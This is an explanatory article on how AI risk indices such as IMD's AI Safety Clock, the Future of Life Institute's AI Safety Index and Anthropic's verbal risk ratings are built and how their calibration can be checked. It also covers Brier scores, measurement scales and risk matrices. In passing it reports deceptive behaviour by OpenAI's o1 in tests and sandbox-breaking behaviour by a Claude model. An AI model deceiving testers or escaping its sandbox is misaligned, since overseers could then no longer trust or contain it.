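# Calibrating an AI risk index: how expert judgements become one risk level, and how that level can be checked

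## What is an AI risk index, and what would it mean for one to be calibrated?

An AI risk index is a published level, grade or number that summarises many judgements or measurements of how dangerous artificial intelligence is, or how safely companies are building it. Most such indices ultimately rely on expert opinion, because the harms that worry people most are rare or have not happened yet, so there are few past cases to count. International safety standards define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to AI. An index combines probability and severity, often across many possible harms, into a single result.

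The term "AI risk index" covers four different things. Some indices describe the state of the world. The *AI Safety Clock*, run by the Swiss business school IMD, represents how near humanity is to serious harm from AI that escapes human control. In March, IMD (2026) moved it from 20 minutes to midnight to 18. Others grade companies. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded the safety practices of nine developers, and the grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for three others. A third kind is a developer's verdict on one of its own models, such as Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in Claude Fable 5.1 as "low rather than very low". A fourth kind is a table of expert-rated risks, such as the one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which is based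 on the answers of 272 experts on 24 risks.

A developer's scorecard grade does not measure how much risk the developer adds, which also depends on how capable its models are. A careless developer with a weak model may deserve its F and still add less risk than a careful, top-scoring developer with a very strong model. Scores on tests of what AI systems can do are also different from risk estimates. Touzet and colleagues treat capability as a source of risk, so a capability score is an input to a risk estimate.

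### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Calibrating a thermometer means checking it against known temperatures. It is less clear what an AI risk index should be checked against, and people use "calibration" to mean three separate checks.

Calibration against outcomes, the sense used in forecasting, is a match between reported probabilities and the long-run share of events that happen (Merkle and Hartman, 2018, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*). A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 20% of the days for which she gives a 20% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Ranges can be calibrated too. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of expert judgement in safety engineering, compares estimating a risk to guessing the number of marbles in a jar. If someone gives many such ranges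 and is 90% sure of each, about 90% of them should contain the true number. A lower share indicates overconfidence, and a higher share indicates underconfidence. Saeri and colleagues do not claim this kind of calibration for their table. They write that its values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

An index is calibrated against experts, rather than outcomes, if it gives the level that a well-run group of experts would give on the same evidence. This check can be run without waiting for a catastrophe. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did something close to it. Anthropic had argued in a February 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's reviewers examined the argument, along with material that Anthropic had not made public, and did not think the report adequately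 supported its conclusion. They were judging the argument rather than estimating the risk, and a reviewer could find the argument weak and still think the risk very low. In a full check, the panel would settle on its own level before seeing the developer's.

The value of an index's agreement with experts depends on how reliable those experts are, because an index that matches its panel exactly also repeats all of the panel's errors. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing only where people understand the causes at work, and that every kind of expertise is weakest where relevant past data are scarce and the causes obscure. For catastrophic AI risk, the data are scarce and the causes are obscure.

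Calibration can also mean getting raters to use the scale in the same way, so that one reviewer's C+ stands for the same quality of work as another's. The usual measure is inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different raters give the same case the same rating. The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers decide which evidence in a domain matters most, and acknowledges an "inherent tension" between that freedom and consistency across the panel. Rae and Alexander argue that accuracy requires agreement, since if experts give widely different answers to the same question, most of them must be wrong.

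An index can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose two raters study the files on ten AI systems and estimate each system's chance of a serious accident within a year. One rater puts every system at 10%, the other puts every system at 30%, and the index shows the average, 20%. Two of the ten then have accidents. The index is calibrated against outcomes, but its raters disagreed about every system. It would have shown 10% with two raters like the first, or 30% with two like the second.

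Now suppose that both raters and a large panel convened to check them had trained from the same manual and all said 5%. They agree perfectly and the index matches the experts, yet accidents happen four times as often as the index implies. Or suppose the publisher ignores the files and gives every system last year's accident rate as its risk level. If the rate holds steady, the index matches outcomes well, but any panel that had read the files would rate some systems far above that level and others far below it.

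Whether the outcome check applies depends on what an index is for. Some scholars hold that risk assessments document how people reached a decision and do not measure anything outside it. Rae and Alexander accept that "accuracy" means little for an assessment with only that purpose, but insist that an estimate must describe the world well if it is used to decide how to reduce the risk. IMD says it is not trying to predict uncontrolled AI and that its clock's position is symbolic. But it also hopes the clock will help policymakers and business leaders make informed decisions, so by Rae and Alexander's standard the outcome check applies.

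### Resolution and the Brier score

The publisher who prints last year's rate against every system is calibrated and of no use to anyone choosing which system to inspect. A good forecaster also tells cases apart, with high probabilities for events that go on to happen and low ones for events that do not. This skill is called resolution, or discrimination. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both calibration and resolution in a single figure. For events that either happen or do not, Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives it as:

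B = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of events, p is the probability that the forecaster stated for an event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is therefore the average squared gap between forecast and fact. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Merkle and Hartman use a version that adds up the gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

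In the earlier example, two of the ten systems have accidents. A forecaster who gives each system a 20% chance is off by 0.8 on the two accidents and by 0.2 on the other eight systems, so her score is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16. She is perfectly calibrated, since 20% of the events she put at 20% happened. A second forecaster gives 70% to the two systems that have accidents and 10% to the other eight. His score is (2 × 0.09 + 8 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.026, about a sixth of hers. He is less well calibrated, because his 70% events always happened and his 10% events never did, but his score is better because he distinguished the systems that had accidents from those that didn't.

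In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split the score into parts that make this visible:

B = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Computing them starts with sorting the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Murphy called this term "reliability", though it doesn't measure agreement between raters. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's share and the overall share, here 20%. Both averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by the share that didn't happen, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. It depends only on the events, and it equals the score of someone who knows only the overall rate.

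| Forecasts for the ten systems | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 40% for five, among them the two with accidents; 0% for the other five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 70% for the two with accidents; 10% for the other eight | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.026 |

An index that never changes level has zero resolution, like the forecasters in the top two rows. The choice of level affects only how well calibrated it is.

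Merkle and Hartman call a person who always states the overall rate a "base rate judge", and use that person's score as the benchmark to beat. Siegert warns that this benchmark can be too easy to beat when events follow a trend. When he assessed forecasts of European summer temperatures against a simple projection from the previous summer instead of the long-run average, their apparent resolution fell by nearly half. Yearly counts of AI incidents may well climb, so an AI risk index might beat the long-run average only by following a rise that a straight-line projection would also capture.

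Ten events are also far too few to judge whether a forecaster is calibrated. If each system has a 20% chance of an accident, and the accidents are independent, exactly two will occur about 30% of the time. If the chance is 10%, exactly two will still occur about 19% of the time, so two accidents in ten only slightly favour a forecaster who said 20% over one who said 10%. Another problem is that Murphy's split suits one kind of event repeated many times, such as rain or no rain. Merkle and Hartman had to rework it for tournaments that mix elections, wars and share prices, and an AI risk index typically covers different kinds of events too.

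### What each kind of scale allows

All of this arithmetic needs probabilities, but most published risk levels are not probabilities. People still start from the classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, where the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) sorted scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing what they represent.

An ordinal scale shows only the order of its values. The classic example is mineral hardness, where a higher number means a harder mineral but the steps need not be equal. Letter grades and ratings such as "very low", "low" and "high" are also ordinal. Any set of numbers that keeps the order can represent the ratings equally well, so the median (the middle rating) is safe to use, but the mean is not because it depends on the numbers chosen.

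Suppose three reviewers give one company A, D and D, and another company C, C and D. On the usual American conversion, which the Future of Life Institute uses, A is 4, C is 2 and D is 1, so the first company ranks higher, with an average of 2.0 against 1.67. But if the step from D to C is larger than the steps above it, and C should count as 3, the second company averages 2.33 and ranks higher. The second company has the higher median grade in both cases, C against D.

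Stevens admitted that such averages often lead to fruitful results, and said only that they are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal. But usually nobody knows how unequal they are. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval*, points out that we cannot say whether "strongly agree" on a survey lies as far from "agree" as "agree" does from "neutral". Some statisticians, among them Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject the whole classification as a guide to practice. Their objection bears on how strictly to apply the rules, but it gives us no more information about the distance from D to C.

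An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Means and differences are meaningful on such a scale, but ratios are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes, for example, that 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. So even if letter grades had equal steps, Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 would not mean that Anthropic is eight times as safe.

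Ratios need a true zero, as lengths and durations have. The minutes on a symbolic clock don't measure time, although they look like durations, and nothing guarantees that the move from 20 to 18 equals the move from 12 to 10. Different clocks also don't share a unit. The Nation's *Doomsday Clock* (2026) reports that the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets for global catastrophe in general, stood at 85 seconds in 2026. The ratio of IMD's 18 minutes to those 85 seconds has no sensible meaning.

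Probability has a true zero and a fixed unit, so its values can't be relabelled. A 20% probability is twice a 10% probability, and calling it 40% would change the claim. Stevens later called this kind of scale "absolute", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Saeri and colleagues publish both severity ratings and probabilities, and two risks can match on one but differ on the other. Dangerous capabilities and competitive races between developers both score 3.49 on the five-point severity scale, but the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm is 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive races, with overlapping margins of error.

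The Brier formula needs a probability, so it cannot score a grade such as C+ or a clock position. The publisher would first have to tie the grade or position to the probability of an event that outsiders can observe by a stated date. For example, IMD might declare that 18 minutes to midnight means a 3% chance that an AI system acting without authorisation causes a billion dollars of damage before the end of 2027.

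An index that names the event it grades for, but gives no probabilities, can still be partly checked. Resolution in Murphy's split depends on how often the event happened in each group, not on the group's label, so anyone can compute it for grades of C, D and F as well as for forecasts of 10% and 20%. If companies with an F went on to have serious incidents more often than companies with a C, the grades would be informative, though nobody could yet call them calibrated. The order of the grades needs a separate check, because resolution squares each group's distance from the overall rate and so comes out the same if the worse grades went to the safer companies. With enough cases, the share observed at each grade could become the probability attached to it, which is how Siegert corrects a miscalibrated forecaster. Those cases will accumulate slowly with nine companies and two sets of grades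 a year.

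## How do existing AI indices arrive at their level?

IMD and the Future of Life Institute each turn a large body of public evidence into a single figure. IMD has published little about how it does this, while the Future of Life Institute has published most of its procedure.

### The IMD AI Safety Clock

The clock counts down to "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", or UAGI. IMD uses the term for a system that excels at cognitive tasks, adapts to many settings, works without supervision and can act on the physical world. Descriptions of midnight vary. In its launch notice, IMD (2024) defined it as the point when UAGI "could inflict significant harm on humanity". IMD (2025) described it as the moment when UAGI could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests. Michael Wade, the strategy professor who created the clock, wrote in his TIME magazine article *I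 Launched the AI Safety Clock* of a tipping point where UAGI could bring about existential risks.

These are different events, since an AI system that blacked out a large city would do significant harm without threatening humanity's survival. All of the definitions also depend on the word "could", so midnight is when the danger starts, which may be long before any disaster. People could argue for years about whether midnight had already passed.

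To set the hands, IMD first gathers news through a proprietary dashboard that follows over 1,000 websites, 3,470 news feeds and various expert reports. Staff add manual research. On the technical side, they look at language models, chips, robots, weapons, critical infrastructure and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). On the regulatory side, they look at laws, official guidelines and developers' own safety policies. They then consider three dimensions of AI: sophistication (how well it reasons and solves problems), autonomy (how far it works without human input) and execution (its ability to act on the world through infrastructure, social networks or weapons).

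IMD does not explain how it picks out the items that matter, how it scores a dimension or how it combines the dimensions. The combining method makes a large difference. IMD argues that the dimensions magnify each other, and that a clever and independent system still poses limited risk if it can't carry out its plans. Taken literally, this implies something like multiplying the scores. Suppose a team scores sophistication at 9 out of 10, autonomy at 9 and execution at 1. The average is 6.3 out of 10. IMD (2024) says its dial runs from 11 p.m. to midnight, so the hand would stand at about 22 minutes to midnight. If the team instead multiplies the scores as fractions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), it gets 0.08, and the hand would stand at 55 minutes to midnight.

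IMD says that it also uses "subjective assessments from independent experts", and that combining assessments from people with different expertise improves accuracy. But its method page doesn't name the experts or give their number, the question they answered or the rule for combining their answers. The launch notice credits the first setting to a team at IMD's research centre. IMD also collects published estimates, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance of human extinction within 30 years, though it regards most such predictions as speculative and its own approach as more rigorous. It concedes that "few, if any, true experts exist in the AGI risk space".

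IMD has published five readings, each with reasons:

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Reasons IMD gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid advances in language models; early signs of agents; little ability to act in the physical world |
| 18 December 2024 | 26 | Stronger open-source models; new agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft; competition in AI chips; partnerships between AI companies and the defence sector; deceptive behaviour by OpenAI's o1 model in tests; expected deregulation in the US |
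| 25 February 2025 | 24 | Cheap, powerful open models such as DeepSeek's; more autonomous agents; huge US and Chinese investment; US deregulation; companies putting commercial speed before safety |
| 19 September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5 and other stronger models; agents deployed across whole companies; AI weapons; humanoid robots; a US plan to put AI into critical infrastructure |
| 16 March 2026 | 18 | Four flagship models in 25 days; agents in everyday office software; AI in robots and armed forces; US pressure on developers to remove safeguards, while the EU began enforcing its AI law |

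IMD's page still showed 18 minutes in early December 2026, which was the longest it had gone without a new reading since the launch. It's unclear whether IMD looked again and found no change, or has not looked. In March, IMD wrote that the next move would probably depend on whether AI crosses certain thresholds, including fully autonomous agents that run continuously across organisations with minimal oversight, and models that coordinate with other AI systems. IMD did not give a measure for either threshold.

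The reasons IMD gives are also nearly all reasons to move the clock forward. IMD says that effective regulation could slow the clock or even turn it back, but all four moves have been forward. The March reading came just as the EU gained the power to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their global revenue. IMD may have added four minutes for new technology and taken off two for European enforcement, or added two for technology and taken off nothing for enforcement. A reader who thinks that European enforcement matters a lot, or not at all, can't adjust the figure to match.

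Explaining a level by listing what is new can also count the same development twice. In September 2025, IMD wrote that agentic AI had "crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment", and moved the clock. In March 2026, it used the same words for the defining change of the six months since, and moved the clock again. Agents may well have continued to spread, but a technology crosses from experimentation to mainstream only once. IMD justifies each move from the previous position and has never published a derivation of the whole reading from scratch, so any double counting stays in the total. If each of the four moves had been one minute too large, the clock should now stand at 22.

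IMD has also left its published method unchanged while moving the clock's hands, although it promised at the start to update the method regularly. The questions and answers on its method page still give 29 minutes as the finding, and still list California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, among promising regulatory efforts.

### The Doomsday Clock as a model

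IMD borrowed its clock image from the Doomsday Clock, which began as a magazine cover. In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a journal founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bomb. She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

The journal's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, then moved the hands at his own discretion until he died in 1973. A Science and Security Board has set them since. According to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, the board has 18 members, whose fields range from diplomacy and military history to nuclear science. They meet twice a year, consult colleagues and a Board of Sponsors that includes Nobel laureates, and announce the setting each January.

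The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists doesn't use a formula to set the Doomsday Clock. In The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained that nobody feeds data into a computer to get the time. In a 2021 interview that appears in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), she said the experts must "set aside all nuance" and say whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. That gives the board a direction, but how it then settles on a number is secret. *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, a 2016 Scientific American blog post, reports that the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, said the Bulletin doesn't reveal the specifics of the procedure.

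In January, the board moved the clock to its current setting of 85 seconds to midnight, the closest so far. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) lists AI among the reasons, alongside the nuclear arms race, climate change and biological threats. The board's concerns about AI include its use by the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces and its effect on public information. IMD's clock differs mainly in that it covers a single hazard and draws on a dashboard.

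### Whether such clocks inform anyone

Soon after IMD's launch, Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* dismissed the new clock as a stale Cold War metaphor used for hype. The article objected that Wade's professorship was funded by TONOMUS, a subsidiary of NEOM, the city that Saudi Arabia is trying to build in the desert. It also argued that although the Bulletin's clock may look inscrutable, specialists publish research behind it all year, and IMD had no such backing.

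The funding is a reason to examine the clock more closely, but it doesn't show that the 29-minute reading was wrong. Gizmodo called fear of AI systems "doomerism about word calculators", a view that is hard to defend now. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was describing an Anthropic system, Mythos, that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks on them without human guidance. Gizmodo's complaint that the readings lack support still has some force, because the long articles IMD publishes with them describe events but don't show how the number was derived.

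The Scientific American post on the Doomsday Clock makes the more basic criticism that a clock of this kind "doesn't actually measure anything". A nuclear war could happen within hours, while the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more to melt, so one minute on the dial might stand for a day or a hundred years. The post concludes that the clock really measures how worried the board is.

IMD avoids part of this problem by tracking a single hazard, an AI system escaping control, but it doesn't keep to that hazard strictly. Its March article also covers job cuts at the payments company Block and a UN finding that women's jobs are more exposed to automation than men's. Neither has much to do with an AI system escaping control, and IMD doesn't say whether they affected the reading.

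A change in a measure of worry is evidence of a change in danger if the same people answer the same question every year and their worry tends to rise when the danger does. These conditions are hard to meet, and critics of the Doomsday Clock argue that it doesn't meet them. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* cites the nuclear historian Stephen Schwartz, who held that nobody can compare settings from before 2007 with later ones, because the Bulletin added climate change that year. The New Statesman objects that the clock has never stood further than 17 minutes from midnight, and likens it to a scale from 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. IMD's clock has more room to move, since its readings have run from about halfway round the hour to 70% of the way. But nobody outside IMD knows whose worry its clock records, or whether the same people were asked each time.

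IMD responds that the clock is "a signal of trends" and isn't intended as a prediction. This position is reasonable, but if only the trend counts, "18 minutes" means only that risk is higher than it was at 20. IMD's own people have also made claims about the level itself. In his article, Wade wrote that if uncontrolled AGI is on the horizon "we are now about halfway there", and that this was "based on hard data". At the launch he said the world was passing from medium risk to high risk.

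The clock's trend is also hard to read. The hands slowed during the clock's first year, which IMD presented in September 2025 as a sign of "the accelerating pace of risk escalation". They moved about one minute a month in the first three months, about 0.9 and then 0.6 minutes a month over the next two periods, and about 0.3 in the six months to March 2026. If the minutes are not equal steps, these rates can't be compared, but then it makes no sense for IMD to have called the four minutes of September 2025 the largest adjustment so far. The trend could still be tested against measured indicators of the three dimensions if IMD released its scores for them.

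### The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

Grading companies is easier than judging the fate of humanity, because reviewers can consult existing documents. The institute has graded developers since November 2024, and the Summer 2026 edition is its fourth. Staff chose nine companies, mainly by their models' positions on a public leaderboard in April 2026, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but staff kept it because of its sustained investment in the field.

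The index has 37 indicators in six domains. Some are results, such as scores on Stanford's HELM safety benchmark. Others concern practices, such as whether outside experts test a model before release or whether a company has a decent whistleblowing policy. Staff kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added one on serious safety incidents and one on military use of AI.

For each indicator, staff then wrote an evidence sheet explaining the indicator's scope, why it was included and what they had found on every company up to 3 June 2026. Most of the evidence is public: technical reports, policies, research papers, benchmark results and press investigations. The sheets also describe relevant laws in China, the EU and the US as background, not as grading criteria. To fill gaps, the institute sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered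 it, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

Seven reviewers received the sheets. Among them were the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance scholar Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth campaign for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains assigned to them, giving every company a letter per domain against a written scale of absolute standards. The indicators within a domain had no fixed weights. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, and averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. The number of indicators is in brackets:

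| Company | Overall | Risk assessment (6) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance and accountability (4) | Information sharing (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
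| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The reviewers' freedom over weights had visible effects. Military use was one of the new indicators. According to the report, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on it, and xAI and Mistral also sought defence work. Yet reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, which they criticised for "questionable military engagements". They may have thought Anthropic's conduct was worse, or its case may simply have been the one that had been in the news.

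Missing evidence also made companies hard to assess. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. The institute admits that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A company that ignores the survey leaves reviewers with less evidence and also loses credit for information sharing, because answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in that category.

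Assigning reviewers to domains makes sense, since few people are expert in both whistleblower protection and the control of advanced AI. But strict and lenient reviewers may not be spread evenly across domains. The report calls existential safety the industry's weakest domain, and the reviewers' comments, which describe even the leading companies' plans as "entirely inadequate", support that. If stricter reviewers graded that domain, though, their strictness would account for part of the gap between it and the others. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from strict grading.

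Averaging across domains also involves a judgement about what matters that nobody on the panel made. Every domain counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, an indicator on safety frameworks would make up 1/24 of the overall score and one on information sharing only 1/60. Strength in one domain also offsets weakness in another, so Anthropic can get a D+ for its preparations against losing control of advanced AI and still come first with a C+. Someone who thinks that losing control would outweigh everything else would not average the grades, and might instead use a company's lowest domain grade as its overall grade.

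The final step converts the score back into a letter. With pluses and minuses, a B- is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0 and a D- 0.7. All nine letters in the table are consistent with rounding down to the highest grade that a company has fully reached. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, becomes a C+ even though it is much closer to a B-. The report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. By that rule the C is right, because OpenAI's 2.28 is just below 2.3. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, six of the nine companies would have been one step higher, and one company rather than three would have received an F.

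## What do "low", "high" and "catastrophic" mean as numbers?

The Future of Life Institute publishes the number behind each of its letter grades. Developers often rate the risk from their own models with just a word, such as "low", so readers have to guess the number.

### How people read probability words

Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes how far such guesses can differ. Kent helped to run the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which wrote in 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from a 20% chance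 to an 80% chance.

Kent proposed fixed meanings. "Probable" would stand for 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" for 7%, give or take about 5. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought that figures made judgements look more precise than they were. That is a fair objection to a single figure such as 65%, but a range such as 50% to 80% does not imply the same precision. Readers also learn far more from such a range than from a phrase that its own writers took to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

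The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, gives its probability terms fixed meanings. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, found that people's interpretations differed substantially from these meanings, even when they had the table of definitions to hand. Their larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), covered 24 countries and 17 languages. It found that readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean something less likely and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely.

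Printing the range beside the word helped. In the 2014 study it brought readings closer to the official ranges, and people told the terms apart better. But the range has to be where people read the word, because a separate page of definitions does little. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), showed 924 people statements that used the official probability terms of the US intelligence agencies. Without definitions, 32% of readings matched the official meanings. Putting the range in brackets after the word raised this to 66%, which still left a third of readings wrong. A link to the full table, or a box that popped up when the mouse was over the word, made no substantial difference.

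Scales like the IPCC's also have too few terms for very small probabilities, where distinctions matter most for AI risk. The lowest IPCC term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0% to 1%. A 1% chance of a catastrophe means a hundred times as many expected deaths as a 0.01% chance of the same catastrophe, but both would get the same label.

### A developer's "low"

In November 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5.2 a "low" risk rating for dangerous behaviour in high-stakes settings, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

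The rating came without a probability or a range. Anthropic had moved to "low" three months earlier, in its August report on the risks from its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section of definitions, but its main claims are all in words ("unlikely", "very unlikely", "somewhat likely"). Anyone who reads the rating in a summary or a news story sees only the word.

Words are especially awkward in an argument with several steps, because differences in interpretation can multiply. Two of the report's claims are that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If one reader takes these phrases as 1% and 70%, the chance that the misalignment exists and goes unmitigated is 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3%. A reader who takes them as 10% and 55% gets 0.10 × 0.45, or 4.5%, fifteen times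 as much. Both readings are fair, and 1% and 10% both count as "very unlikely" in IPCC terms.

A verbal level also hides the size of a change. In April, Anthropic judged the overall risk from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the risk went up but the label stayed the same. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company changed the label from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Outsiders can't tell whether the August increase was bigger than the April one. Even Anthropic has mixed up the levels, and in June it corrected the summary of its technical report on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" where the relevant section had "very low".

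Outside reviewers have the same difficulty. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that, on the original evidence alone, its reviewers would probably have disagreed with the "very low" in Anthropic's February report, but that more evidence had appeared since. That disagreement would have been about the risk itself if Anthropic meant 0.1% and the reviewers thought 2%, but only about what to call it if both had 0.5% in mind.

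A rating of "low" already implies some upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, even if the developer has no data from which to calculate that probability. By publishing the limit, for example "below 1% a year", the developer would claim nothing more than it must already believe, and reviewers could then argue with the figure. A developer could still reasonably object that newspapers would quote the figure as if someone had measured it.

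### Risk matrices

"Low risk" is harder to put a number on than "unlikely" because risk depends on severity as well as probability. A common way to combine the two is a risk matrix, a grid that turns a probability rating and a severity rating into a risk rating. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each counts as low below 1/3, medium from 1/3 to 2/3, and high above 2/3. In a simple matrix, a risk is low if either rating is low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Expected loss, by contrast, is probability multiplied by severity.

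| Probability | Severity | The two ratings | Matrix result | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.34 | Medium, medium | Medium | 0.12 |
| 0.32 | 0.66 | Low, medium | Low | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | Low, high | Low | 0.27 |

The only risk rated medium has the smallest expected loss, so a manager who dealt with medium risks before low ones would handle them in the wrong order.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described this fault and several others in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks, partly because very different risks can share a cell. He also found that when the more severe harms are the less probable ones, as in the table, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many AI risks follow this pattern,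 since biased or false outputs are common while a pandemic engineered with AI's help would be rare.

Matrices are easier to defend than these results suggest. In the example, a low risk has an expected loss of at most 1/3 × 1, or 0.33, and a high risk has an expected loss of at least 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44. A high risk is therefore always worse than a low one, and every mistake involves a medium rating. Wider bands also help. If each step on both scales is a tenfold increase, users can add the two step numbers, and a risk whose total is at least two higher always has the larger expected loss. Experts can often agree on a tenfold band even when they could not defend a particular number. A matrix also shows its inputs, so a critic can accept the severity rating and challenge only the probability.

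### Risk tiers

Tiers also attach consequences to the levels. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines them as categories of expected harm, each with requirements for developers that are set in advance. The memo came out of an Oxford meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. It argues that tiers force people to decide how much risk they will accept before a system is ready for release, and let the public see that decision. At present, companies mostly make it themselves.

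Caputo and colleagues want to quantify the tiers wherever possible. They suggest, as an illustration, that an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the insignificant harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable. A single limit on expected loss would produce these four judgements only if the serious harm were between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. If it were less than 17 times as bad, a 5% chance of it would be less bad than the acceptable 85% chance of the insignificant harm. If it were more than 95 times as bad, a 1% chance of it would be worse than the unacceptable 95% chance of the insignificant harm. If the serious harm is a million deaths and the insignificant one is a day without email, the ratio is far above 95, so the 1% chance should not be acceptable.

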